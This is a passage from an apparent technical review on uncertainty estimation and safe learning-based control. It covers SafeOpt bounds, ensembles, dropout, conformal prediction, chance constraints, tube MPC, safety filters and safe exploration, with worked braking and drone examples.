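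Researchers studying SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries out controller settings and avoids any whose performance might fall below a safety threshold, reported that every implementation they knew of had replaced the formula for β with a rule of thumb, often a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. Turchetta and colleagues used 2 for their Mars rover.

Fiedler and colleagues tested the constant 2 on 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10, using 10,000 sets of noisy measurements for each. On average, the true function left the interval somewhere in about 27% of the sets, with large differences between functions. The measurements covered only a quarter of the range in which they checked the interval, so many of the violations were probably far from any data. They also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function. With β fixed at 2, 2,862 runs tried an unsafe setting. When they calculated β from a valid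 formula with the correct norm, no run did. When they used a norm of 2.5 in the formula instead of 10, 1,338 runs tried an unsafe setting, although with δ = 0.01 only about 100 should have.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure such algorithms are safe in practice while their safety depends on the norm. They propose using a Lipschitz constant L instead, a limit on how fast the function can change. If a measurement y is off by at most E, the function is at least y − E − Ld at distance d from the measurement. Suppose the car measures 6.2 m/s² of grip with an error of at most 0.2, and grip changes by at most 0.2 m/s² per metre. A manoeuvre that needs 5 m/s² is then safe within 5 metres of the measurement. This guarantee is certain rather than probable if both constants are right.

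In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and they estimate the norm from data instead. Their program generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and sets B to one of the largest norms among them. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for only two. They also ran SafeOpt with guessed norms on a function whose true norm was 5. A guess of 1 led to unsafe trials, while a guess of 25 made the search so cautious that it did not find the best setting. Their method found the best setting without any unsafe trials.

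However, Tokmak and colleagues' guarantee requires the true function's norm to come from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. They acknowledge that this imposes a prior, but reply that guessing B does too.

The Lipschitz constant has the practical advantage of physical units, so an engineer can ask whether grip could ever change by more than 0.2 m/s² per metre. Grip can change faster than that on a road with patches of ice, so the method is unsuitable there, but the engineer can find this out before the car drives. Asking a similar question about the norm is much harder.

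More recent work has sought tighter bounds. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) derives a tight worst-case bound for noise with a known limit. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares several bounds in a simulated control task and finds that the choice of bound substantially affects the success rate. A tighter bound can reduce unnecessary caution, but it does not correct for a constant that the engineer has guessed wrong.

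### Ensembles

Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets. The standard calculation takes about n³ steps for n data points, so doubling the data makes it take eight times as long. Neural networks scale better, but an ordinary network outputs a single prediction with no indication of its error.

An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several networks. The designer trains, say, five networks on the same task, each from different random starting weights. Suppose they predict that a car's next speed will be 19.8, 19.9, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2 metres per second. The combined prediction is the average, 20.0, and the variance of the five predictions, 0.02, serves as the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Each network can also output an estimate of the variance due to random noise. If these estimates average 0.09, the total variance is 0.11 and the standard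 deviation is 0.33 metres per second.

Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one. Five is also a small sample, so even if the predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard deviation calculated from them would typically be off by about a third.

A more serious problem is that the predictions are not independent, because the networks learn from the same data and usually have the same structure. If all the recordings come from dry roads, all five networks may predict that the car will brake on ice as it does on a dry road. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reports this kind of agreement on a wrong prediction in a driving simulation. Disagreement is therefore stronger evidence of an unreliable prediction than agreement is of a correct one.

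### Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian neural networks

Monte Carlo dropout gets a range of predictions from a single network. Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, used it for a network that imitated a slower, optimizing controller. During training, the program randomly switches off some of the network's connections at each step, which is a common way to prevent overfitting. Normally it switches them all back on afterwards. In Monte Carlo dropout, it continues to switch them off at random during use. For a network with two layers, the output is

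ŷ = W₂ diag(z₂) φ(W₁ diag(z₁) x + b₁)

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights, b₁ is an offset, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and z₁ and z₂ are random lists of ones and zeros. The program runs the same input through the network many times with new random lists. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Lee and colleagues estimated the aleatoric part with a second output, s². A usual loss for training such an output is

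(y − μ)²/(2s²) + ½ ln s²

A larger s² reduces the error term of the loss but increases the second term. For an error of 2, raising s² from 1 to 4 lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.2. For an error of 0.1, the same change raises the loss from 0.005 to 0.69. The network therefore minimizes its loss by outputting a large s² only where large errors are common.

In simulations, Lee and colleagues returned control to the optimizing controller when the uncertainty passed a threshold that the program had learned by reinforcement learning. The variance rose when the camera showed a kind of obstacle not in the training data.

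Dropout requires training only one network, but every prediction takes many runs. The variance of these runs also depends on the dropout rate. For example, if a model multiplies its input x by a single weight w, and the program keeps that weight 90% of the time, the standard deviation of the output is 0.3|wx|, whether the designer fitted w to ten measurements or ten thousand. So with a fixed rate, the estimate may not shrink as data arrive, as epistemic uncertainty should. Lee and colleagues instead had the network learn the rate along with the weights.

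A Bayesian neural network gives every weight a probability distribution. The designer begins with a broad distribution and uses Bayes' rule to narrow it with data. The exact calculation is impractical for large networks, so programs usually fit a simpler distribution, often an independent normal distribution for each weight. To estimate a prediction's uncertainty, the program draws several sets of weights from the fitted distribution, runs the network with each, and calculates the variance of the outputs.

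Each weight now needs both a mean and a standard deviation, which doubles the number of parameters. Lee and colleagues chose dropout to avoid this because their controller was meant to run on a vehicle's own computer. Treating the weights as independent also loses information. If the data determine the sum of two weights precisely but neither weight individually, independent distributions cannot represent that. The approximate distribution is often too narrow, which makes the network's uncertainty estimates too low for inputs unlike the training data.

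### Error bounds that grow with distance from the data

All of these network methods can estimate low uncertainty far from any training data. Ensembles, for example, have no built-in dependence on distance from the data. Some newer methods put a Gaussian process on a network's final layer, but the earlier layers may map two very different inputs to nearly the same internal values. An unfamiliar input then appears close to the training data, and the estimated uncertainty is too low.

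Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, derive a bound that depends directly on distance. They start with a simple case in which the true function and the network both have a Lipschitz constant of L. If they agree at a training point, then at distance d each can have moved by at most Ld, possibly in opposite directions. Allowing for measurement noise of at most ε, the error is no more than

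2Ld + ε

If L is 0.1 per metre and ε is 0.1, the bound is 1.1 at 5 metres and 4.1 at 20 metres.

This is often too cautious to be useful, so Ataei and colleagues tighten it with splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. When the error at the knots is zero, the error between them has a known limit. For straight-line interpolation between knots a and b, it is

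(M/2)|(x − a)(x − b)|

where M limits how fast the function's slope can change. Halfway between two knots 10 metres apart, with M = 0.01 per metre squared, the limit is 0.125.

The K-DAREK network passes each input through ordinary layers and then through splines. During training, the program rescales the weights of the ordinary layers to keep those layers' Lipschitz constants below a chosen value. The total error bound is the error from the earlier layers, multiplied by the most that the splines can magnify it, plus the spline layer's own error.

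Ataei and colleagues report that K-DAREK is about four times faster than an ensemble of similar networks. In a simulated navigation task with several moving agents, it reduced the average collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1%. Its worst-case bound applies to the prediction error and holds only if the assumed Lipschitz constants are correct, so the method depends on the same kind of knowledge as the one that Fiedler and colleagues proposed for SafeOpt. Ataei and colleagues also measured how often the error exceeds the bound when the Lipschitz constant is set too low.

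### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction measures the model's errors on data held out of training and uses them to set the size of future prediction intervals. It makes no assumptions about how smooth the function is.

Suppose the designer has 99 such measurements and wants intervals that contain the truth 90% of the time. The program calculates the absolute error of the model's prediction for each one, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the 90th. If that error is 0.3 metres, every future interval is the model's prediction ± 0.3 metres. In general, for n calibration errors and a target miss rate of α, the program takes the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

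This works if the 99 old errors and the error of the next prediction are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors is at least 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the intervals will then be wide.

The 90% coverage is an average over different calibration sets. For a single set of 99 errors, the true coverage is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90%. Higher coverage needs more data, and a 99.9% interval requires at least 999 calibration errors, because with fewer the rank given by the formula is larger than the number of errors.

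Coverage is also an average over states. If a car spends 90% of its time on straight roads, with 95% coverage there, and 10% on bends, with 45% coverage, overall coverage is 90%. Dividing each calibration error by the standard deviation from an ensemble or a Gaussian process before sorting can make coverage more even, because the resulting interval is wider where the estimated uncertainty is higher. If the 90th smallest ratio is 3.1, the program uses 3.1 standard deviations. This factor comes from data, unlike the fixed value of 2 in SafeOpt, but it does not guarantee coverage at every state at once.

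A controller can easily break exchangeability. Suppose the model's calibration errors were measured on recordings of a careful human driver who slows down early for bends, and they give an interval of 0.3 metres. The controller uses this interval to calculate that it has half a metre to spare, so it takes the bends faster. The tyres then slide more than they did in any of the recordings, and the model's errors grow to 0.6 metres, so the interval that was correct for the human's driving no longer covers them.

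Even with the same driver, consecutive measurements are not exchangeable, because an error at one moment tends to persist into the next. In one part of their method, Cao and Bansal therefore treat each drive as a single item. They calculate a high quantile of the errors within each drive and apply conformal prediction to those quantiles, so 20 drives of 1,000 steps each count as 20 calibration items, not 20,000. A new drive must still be exchangeable with the old ones, and it may not be if the controller has changed.

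### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the intervals while the machine runs. After each prediction, the program checks whether the true value fell inside the interval and updates the miss rate it uses for the next one:

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − err)

Here α is the target miss rate, λ is the step size, and err is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises α(t) by 0.005. Nine hits undo one miss, so α(t) stays roughly level when one prediction in ten misses.

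α(t) falls quickly after repeated errors. If the first three predictions all miss, it goes from 0.1 to 0.055, then to 0.01, then to −0.035. The first three values give intervals with target coverage of 90%, 94.5% and 99%, and the negative value makes the interval infinite.

Cao and Bansal give a known limit on how far the average miss rate over T steps can be from its target:

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ)

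With these values the limit is 0.95/(0.05T), or 19/T. After 100 steps the limit is 0.19, so the miss rate could be from 0 to 29%. After 1,900 steps the miss rate is within one percentage point of the target.

The limit on the average miss rate comes from adding up all the updates to α(t). Their sum, the total change in α(t), equals λ times the sum of the differences between α and err, so the average miss rate differs from α by the total change divided by λT. α(t) can never move far, because a value of zero or below makes the interval infinite, so the next prediction cannot miss, and a value of one or above makes it empty, so the next prediction must miss. The derivation does not rely on exchangeability, so the limit still holds when the controller changes its behaviour.

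A larger step size tightens the limit, which is 2.8/T when λ = 0.5. But a single miss then lowers α(t) by 0.45, enough to make the interval infinite immediately. An infinite interval contains every outcome, so it gives the controller no basis for choosing between actions. Partly for this reason, Cao and Bansal set a maximum interval size, and their guarantee allows for some extra misses in return.

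The limit applies to the average over time, not to any particular moment. A car could reach 90% coverage over 1,000 predictions with all 100 misses on the one bend where it nearly left the road. A program that alternated nine infinite intervals with one empty one would also reach 90% coverage, although its intervals would contain no information. The method also reacts only after an error. The wider intervals may come in time if the error builds up over several seconds, as on a gradually wetter road, but they come too late if the first large error is a collision.

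### Checking calibration

To check an uncertainty estimate, a designer needs data that were not used to train the model or set its intervals. Suppose there are 200 such measurements. For each one, the program calculates intervals that should contain the true value 50% of the time, 90% of the time, and so on. It then counts how often they do. If the 90% intervals contain only 150 of the 200 true values, coverage is 75% and the model is overconfident. If the measurements are independent, chance alone would usually move coverage by only about 2 percentage points.

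A related check divides each error by its stated standard deviation and squares the result. These values should average about 1. An average of 4 suggests the errors are typically twice as large as stated.

Researchers disagree about whether correct coverage at every level is enough to call a regression model calibrated. Suppose a car's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres on straight roads and 0.3 on bends, and half the test data come from each. A faulty model estimates 0.3 on straight roads and 0.1 on bends. The designer notices that the intervals miss too often and multiplies both estimates by 2.34. The 90% intervals are now ±1.15 metres on straight roads, where they contain practically every true value, and ±0.38 metres on bends, where they contain 80%. Overall coverage is 90%, so the model passes the check at that level, and a similar correction would work at every other level,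 but its intervals are still narrower on bends, where the errors are larger.

A stricter definition groups predictions by their estimated standard deviation and requires the spread of the errors in each group to match it. The faulty model fails this test. However, a model that gives the same standard deviation everywhere can pass, because all its predictions fall into one group and the estimate only has to be right on average. Designers therefore also check how narrow the intervals are, since a model that distinguishes easy states from hard ones can usually achieve the same coverage with narrower intervals.

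The strictest definition requires the stated distribution to be correct at every state. This would be the ideal basis for a safety argument, but testing it would take many measurements at each state, and a machine with continuous states almost never visits the same one twice. A practical compromise is to check coverage separately for groups chosen from domain knowledge, such as bends, wet roads and states close to an obstacle. For safety, it also makes sense to count misses in each direction separately, since a car is not harmed by being further from a wall than predicted.

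Tambon and colleagues found little variety in the data sets and types of model used in the research they reviewed, so a method that does well in published tests may not do as well on another machine.

### Why a test on recorded data can mislead

An estimate can pass all of these checks on recorded data and still fail once the controller acts on it. One reason is that a controller plans several steps ahead, while the test may cover only one. Each prediction in a one-step test starts from a recorded state that the machine reached, but each prediction in a plan after the first starts from the previous prediction, including its error. After 20 steps, the model may be making predictions for states that no machine could reach, and the one-step test doesn't measure its accuracy there. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that simulate their surroundings, lists compounding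 prediction errors among the field's persistent problems.

Another reason is that a controller uses the model's predictions to choose its actions. Suppose it compares 100 possible paths, all of which would break the clearance criterion by 0.1 metres. The predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, which the model states correctly. If the controller chooses the path with the largest predicted margin, it will tend to pick one with a large, favourable error. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 0.25 metres, so the chosen path appears to meet the criterion with about 0.15 metres to spare.

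About 90 of the 100 paths have a true margin inside their 90% interval, so the model is well calibrated. But the true margin of the chosen path lies below its interval more than 99% of the time. In practice the effect is usually smaller, because similar paths have similar errors, but it grows with the number of paths the controller compares. A designer can detect it by checking coverage only on the actions the controller selects. A recording of another driver may not include those actions.

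## Turning criterion and uncertainty into limits on action

A controller with a safety criterion and a well-checked uncertainty estimate still needs a rule for combining them. It can penalize uncertainty when choosing actions, require a larger predicted safety margin, cap the probability of breaking the criterion, or hand control to a simpler program when uncertainty is too high. The same estimate can lead to quite different speeds depending on the rule.

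### One braking decision under four rules

Suppose a car is 30 metres from an obstacle and can only brake. Its engineers estimate the deceleration b at 6 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.5. The margin function is the distance left after stopping from speed v:

g = 30 − v²/(2b)

With b = 6, the margin reaches zero at 19.0 m/s, the braking limit found earlier. But at that speed the car hits the obstacle if its brakes are even slightly weaker than estimated, and there is about an even chance that they are.

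The designer can add a margin to the criterion by planning on a deceleration two standard deviations below the mean, or 5 m/s². The speed limit is then √(2 × 5 × 30) = 17.3 m/s. If the brakes achieve the mean deceleration, a car travelling at this limit stops 5 metres short of the obstacle.

More data can recover some of the lost speed. Suppose the engineers run three braking tests that average 6 m/s², each with a measurement noise standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². If the errors are independent, precision (one divided by the variance) adds, so it rises from 4 to 4 + 3 × 4 = 16. The standard deviation of the estimate halves to 0.25 m/s², and planning on 5.5 m/s² allows a speed of 18.2 m/s. If all three tests used the same badly calibrated sensor, their errors would not be independent, and the higher limit would be unjustified.

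A tightened margin works well when engineers can bound the error but do not know which errors are likely. It gives too little protection if the estimate is overconfident, and it can rule out every action if the estimate is very uncertain. With a standard deviation of 3 m/s², for example, the designer would have to assume no braking at all.

A chance constraint requires P(g < 0) ≤ ε, where ε is the acceptable probability. A normally distributed deceleration is more than two standard deviations below its mean 2.28% of the time, so setting ε to 2.28% gives the same limit of 17.3 m/s. Setting it to 5% allows 17.6 m/s. This rule is useful when someone has already decided how much risk is acceptable, but the limit depends on the shape of the distribution. If the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation, the chance of a deceleration that far below the mean could be as high as 20%. To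 keep the probability within 2.28% for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the car would have to slow to 12.8 m/s.

A chance constraint also doesn't account for how severe a violation is. A car that approaches an obstacle at 17.3 m/s hits it at 5.5 m/s if it brakes at 4.5 m/s², and at 15.5 m/s if it brakes at 1 m/s² on ice, but each collision counts as one violation.

A penalty lets the controller trade risk against performance. Suppose it gains one point for each metre per second and loses 100 points for a collision, on a road with a speed limit of 20 m/s. Its best speed is 16.7 m/s, with a 0.3% chance of failing to stop. If a delivery is late and each metre per second becomes worth ten points, the best speed rises to 17.5 m/s and the risk to 4%. Penalties are therefore best suited to machines for which some failures are acceptable, or that have to act even when no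 action is clearly safe.

A fallback avoids converting uncertainty into a distance or a probability. For example, a monitor might trigger full braking whenever the camera image looks unfamiliar. But the fallback needs enough distance to stop the car. If the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to confirm a problem, the car travels almost 5 metres before it starts to brake. It can therefore approach at only 15.9 m/s if it plans on a deceleration of 5 m/s².

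### Penalties in experiments

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, designed a penalty for robots that learn about collisions by having them. They wanted the robots to crash slowly until they could predict crashes reliably. Their neural network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of controls and produces a score. The logistic function L(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) turns this score into the probability of a collision in the next second or two. Several networks with dropout give the score a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the controller minimizes

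task cost + λ · L(m + ks) · v²

where λ is the weight on collisions and k sets how cautious the robot is. If m is −4 and s is 2, the estimated probability of a collision is 1.8% when k = 0, 12% when k = 1 and 50% when k = 2. Halving the speed reduces the penalty to a quarter, so the robot slows down in unfamiliar surroundings.

To test whether the uncertainty estimate mattered or any extra penalty would have worked, the researchers replaced ks with a constant in a simulated drone. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 worsened task performance without improving safety, and a constant of 100 improved safety but made the drone much too slow. Raising λ while ignoring uncertainty did not reduce collisions, probably because when the model wrongly predicts almost no chance of a collision, the penalty stays small even with a larger weight.

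They also tested a real drone and a radio-controlled car. With the uncertainty term, the drone had far fewer collisions during training, especially at higher speeds, but took longer to approach its target speed of 1.6 m/s. The car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s and performed its task about as well as without the term. The car result combines only two experiments per setting, each with about 15 minutes of driving, so it is weak evidence for an improvement of that size. With or without the uncertainty term, the trained car crashed in about 30% of its runs.

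Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, extended the method to moving pedestrians. Their simulated vehicle chose between 11 headings by minimizing a weighted sum of the collision probability, its variance and the time to the goal. Five networks, each run 20 times with dropout, supplied the mean and variance of the collision probability. Lütjens et al. did not multiply the penalty by speed, because slowing down can be dangerous, for instance on a motorway.

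The vehicle trained with cooperative pedestrians and accurate observations. The researchers then degraded the observations and compared the vehicle with a version that had no variance penalty.

| Test condition | Average uncertainty | Collisions with the variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.36 | About the same |
| Noise in position and velocity | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
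| 20% of observations missing | 1.93 | About the same |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

The uncertainty rose in all four unfamiliar conditions, but a larger rise did not always mean a larger benefit. These conditions also resemble faulty sensors more than unusual pedestrians. When Lütjens and colleagues tested uncooperative pedestrians, the uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that this behaviour may not have been unfamiliar to the network, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when far away, or that dropout may have underestimated the uncertainty. Either way, the variance penalty had little extra uncertainty to penalise in the situation that had motivated the work.

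Penalizing uncertainty too early can also prevent learning. When an obstacle was close to the start, a simulated vehicle with a constant variance penalty got stuck on a policy that crashed in 80% of runs. The researchers solved this by starting with a negative penalty, which rewarded uncertain actions, and gradually raising it. Early crashes were acceptable in simulation, but Schneider's production line had to avoid failure throughout learning and could not have used this method.

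### How uncertainty grows along a predicted path

Controllers often have to predict many steps ahead. In model predictive control, the controller plans a sequence of actions over a fixed period, carries out the first, measures the new state and plans again. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, combined this with a physical model and a Gaussian process that learned what the model left out. For a state with one variable, a simplified version of their formula for the predicted variance is

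s²(i+1) = a²s²(i) + q²

where a is the factor by which an existing error grows in one step and q is the standard deviation of the new error. Suppose q is 0.1 metres and a is 1.1. After 20 steps, the standard deviation is 1.45 metres.

This calculation ignores the corrections that the controller will make as it measures new states. If these corrections shrink an existing error by a fifth at each step, a becomes 0.8 and the standard deviation never exceeds 0.17 metres. Hewing and colleagues therefore included a simple feedback controller in the prediction. Corrections use up some of the available steering or braking, so the researchers tightened the limits on planned actions as well as on states.

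The chance constraint then becomes a requirement on the predicted margin:

g(i) ≥ z · s(i)

Here g(i) is the margin at the mean predicted state, s(i) is its standard deviation, and z depends on the permitted risk, with z = 2 for 2.28%. If the margin in the example above is a distance, the path must keep 2.9 metres of clearance at step 20 without corrections, but 0.33 metres with them.

Hewing and colleagues gave up strict guarantees to make the calculation fast. They approximated every predicted state by a normal distribution and the known dynamics by a straight line around the mean. For the car at 17.3 m/s, a straight-line approximation gives a two-standard-deviation stopping distance of 29.2 metres, although a car braking at 5 m/s² needs 30. The formula also adds an independent model error at each step, the simplification Schneider had warned about, so it underestimates the effect of errors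 that persist.

In one simulation, an underwater vehicle had to change its pitch without letting it fall more than 10 degrees below the target. The vehicle started with no data about the water's nonlinear friction and learned as it moved. A standard linear controller broke the limit during both upward changes, and the cautious controller did better. However, the linear controller ignored the friction as well as the uncertainty, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from caution. Hewing and colleagues also ran their method on miniature race cars, updating the controls every 20 milliseconds. They report that the cars drove faster and more safely than with a controller that used only the physical model.

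### Tubes and predictive safety filters

For a stronger guarantee, a controller can surround its planned path with a tube, a set that contains every state the real system might reach. In 2018, Koller and colleagues built such a tube from ellipsoids, calculating each from the last and adding room for the model's error and the error of the straight-line approximation. The approximation error can accumulate quickly. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (Dubied, Lahr and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a simulated drone, and the tube grew exponentially until the calculation broke down after about one second.

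Dubied and colleagues avoid this by designing a feedback controller in advance that pulls nearby trajectories together at a known rate ρ. In simplified form, the tube's size δ then follows

dδ/dt = −ρδ + w

where w limits the effect of model error and disturbances at the predicted state. If ρ is 0.5 per second and w is 0.1 metres per second, a tube that starts at zero size never exceeds 0.2 metres. The planner tightens each constraint in proportion to δ, so it needs more clearance in places where the Gaussian process has little data. Some systems have no suitable feedback controller, or designers cannot find one, and the method does not apply to them.

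When new data update the model, such a planner may have to reject the plan the machine is already following. Suppose the old data put the deceleration between 5 and 7 m/s² and the updated estimate is 4.8 to 6.4. Planning on 4.8 could make a safe approach look unsafe. If both intervals are valid, the true value is between 5 and 6.4, so Dubied and colleagues keep only the overlap. They also let the planner combine the old and new mean predictions, so the earlier plan remains available.

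In one simulation, a drone had to fly over a hill, where air pushed down by its propellers affected its lift in ways the physical model left out. Updating the model in flight got the drone to its target region 6% sooner and reduced the tracking cost by 9%, compared with using only the 52 measurements taken beforehand. But one round of optimization took 89 milliseconds on a laptop, so two rounds would exceed the 150-millisecond interval between control updates.

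Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter applies similar planning to actions proposed by another controller. The filter searches for a plan that starts with the proposed action, respects the tightened constraints and ends in a set of states already known to be safe. If no such plan exists, it searches for the closest action that has one. If this search also fails, the machine continues with the last plan that met these conditions.

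Suppose the car is 30 metres from the obstacle at 16 m/s, and a learned controller outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². The filter assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s² and checks every 0.1 seconds. It allows the first 0.1 seconds of acceleration, because the car would then need 26.2 metres to stop and have 28.4 left. In the next interval it reduces the acceleration to about 1.6 m/s², which uses up the remaining margin, and then applies the brakes. Unlike a worst-case reachability calculation, which covers every state in advance, the filter only needs to find one safe plan from the present state, but it has to find that plan in time to use it.

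More recent work has tried to set these buffers from data, with less manual tuning. *Data-Driven Safety-Critical Autonomy in Unknown, Unstructured, and Dynamic Environments* (Wei, 2024) uses Gaussian processes and conformal prediction to bound the difference between a simplified robot model and the robot's actual motion. Its planners convert these bounds into safety buffers for a chosen level of risk. Wei tested the methods in simulation and on ground and aerial vehicles.

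### Risk per step and risk per trip

A risk limit that sounds strict for one step can be very loose for a whole trip. If each of 100 independent steps carries a 2% risk, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The 2.28% limit that Hewing and colleagues used in their underwater simulation applied to each constraint at each predicted step, not to the whole run. Compounding that limit over the run in the same way would overstate the vehicle's risk whenever it stayed well inside its constraints.

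By the union bound, the probability of at least one violation is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, so a designer can limit the total risk over 100 steps to 5% by allowing 0.05% per step. If the steps are independent, the actual total is 4.9%, so the bound overestimates the risk only slightly. In the braking example, a risk of 0.05% means planning for a deceleration of 4.4 m/s², which is 3.3 standard deviations below the mean, and approaching at 16.2 m/s. Such a small probability would be difficult to check directly, because the engineers should expect only one failure in 2,000 braking tests.

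The union bound holds whether or not the errors are independent, but it can be much too cautious when they are not. Suppose the car must stop from 17.3 m/s before each of 100 obstacles. If its deceleration varies randomly from one stop to the next, it has about a 90% chance of hitting at least one. If the deceleration is fixed but not known exactly, the car either stops every time or fails at the first obstacle, so the total risk is 2.28%, the same as for a single stop. The risk of a trip therefore depends heavily on whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic, even when the standard deviation is the same.

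Dubied and colleagues use this distinction to limit the risk of an entire run, however long it lasts. They assume that the unknown part of the dynamics is one fixed function, so the risk that it lies outside the Gaussian process's error bound arises only once. They also assume that random disturbances stay within a known set, which the tube covers in full. In their simulation, however, they set the multiplier on the standard deviation to 3 instead of calculating it, and took the limits on the function's slope from the true function. An engineer with a real drone would not have that function, so the simulation does not test the guarantee under realistic conditions.

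### How replanning can evade a risk limit

A robot can exceed its risk limit even if every plan it follows is within the limit. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) gives an example with a limit of 30%. The robot chooses a path with a 30% risk of collision, most of it from the first obstacle. Once it has passed that obstacle, little risk remains, so it switches to a more dangerous path with a risk of just under 30%. The total probability of a collision is about 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%.

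Their solution is to always keep the risk the robot has already taken, plus the expected risk of the remaining path, below the limit. In the example, the robot has used most of its allowance at the first obstacle, so it has to continue on the original path. Model predictive control replans at every step, so limiting only the risk of each new plan can also let the total risk exceed the limit.

Averaging over possible observations creates another loophole. With a limit of 5%, a robot could toss a coin and take a path with a 7.5% risk on heads or a 2.5% risk on tails. Its average risk is 5%, but half the time it takes a path whose known risk exceeds the limit. Axelrod and colleagues therefore require the limit to hold for every sequence of observations. Their method for checking safety during operation also requires the robot to have a complete safe path at all times, which can be stricter than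 necessary. For example, a robot that is certain to get a better view of an obstacle before reaching it cannot wait for that view before choosing a safe path.

One algorithm reduces unnecessary caution by dividing the allowed risk unevenly between obstacles. It uses "shadows", which are regions that contain an uncertain obstacle with at least a given probability. The algorithm enlarges each shadow until it almost touches the robot's path, which gives an upper limit on the chance of hitting that obstacle, and then adds these limits to bound the total risk. Distant obstacles use up almost none of the allowed risk. In one test, the algorithm certified a path that had failed certification when every obstacle got an equal share. In another, a planner with a risk limit of 0.5% found a way out of a box, with a certified risk below 0.26%.

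### Switching to a default policy

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied switching in video streaming, where a program chooses the picture quality for every few seconds of video. If the quality is too high for the connection, playback stalls. A learned program called Pensieve did better than a simple rule, Buffer-Based, on the kind of network it had trained on. On other networks it usually did worse than Buffer-Based, and sometimes worse than choosing at random.

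The researchers tried three signals for switching from Pensieve to the simple rule. The first detected unfamiliar network speeds, the second measured disagreement between five separately trained agents about which action to take, and the third measured disagreement between five estimates of one agent's future reward. To compare the signals fairly, the researchers set the thresholds so that all three versions did equally well on familiar networks. They then tested 30 combinations in which the training and test data came from different sources.

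All three signals improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results on unfamiliar networks. The novelty detector had the best average and worst-case results, while the reward estimates had the best best-case result. Disagreement about actions was the least reliable signal, and its average result was still worse than choosing at random. Rotman and colleagues suggest that separately trained agents can learn different but equally good policies, so they disagree even in familiar conditions. Avoiding false alarms then requires a high threshold, which also misses real problems.

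The protection reduced performance on familiar networks, where all three versions did worse than Pensieve alone but better than the simple rule. A lower threshold would have reduced it further and a higher one would have weakened the protection, so the designer has to decide how much of it to give up.

A video player can also switch to its simple rule at any time, because the rule works from any state and a stall does no lasting harm. The novelty detector waited for three unfamiliar samples in a row before switching, which would be risky in a car approaching an obstacle. The fallback-safe controller from 2023 deals with this by restricting normal operation so that the fallback always remains feasible. The car whose monitor needs 0.3 seconds must therefore approach at no more than 15.9 m/s, even when the monitor has detected nothing wrong.

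## Exploring a Markov decision process without entering unsafe states

A controller that avoids uncertain states stays safe but learns little about them. A rover mapping unknown ground has to enter some of those states, so it must first work out which ones it can enter without damage and then leave.

### The ability to return

Exploration algorithms in reinforcement learning usually send the agent to states it has rarely visited. Their guarantees assume that the process is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) pointed out that most physical systems violate this assumption. For example, a helicopter that has crashed cannot fly again, and a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift cannot get back up.

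They therefore restricted exploration to policies that let the agent, if recalled at a random time, return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level.

This probability has to reflect what the agent does not know. Suppose a rover can drop down a ledge, and there is a 20% chance that the ledge is too high to climb. The chance of getting back is 80%, however often the rover tries. But a planner that uses this 80% average in an ordinary Markov decision process treats every attempt as a new random draw, so a few attempts seem almost certain to work. Schneider's method had the same weakness.

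Finding out whether any policy reaches a given safety level is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every large case. Moldovan and Abbeel solved a stricter problem instead. They used the average transition probabilities but subtracted a penalty for uncertainty about each move. For a move that is possible with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), or 0.32 for the ledge. If a failed climb leaves the rover where it was, the lower bound v on its chance of returning satisfies

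v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32

which gives v = 0.6. The method assumes a 40% chance of getting stuck, twice the true figure, so it errs on the side of caution.

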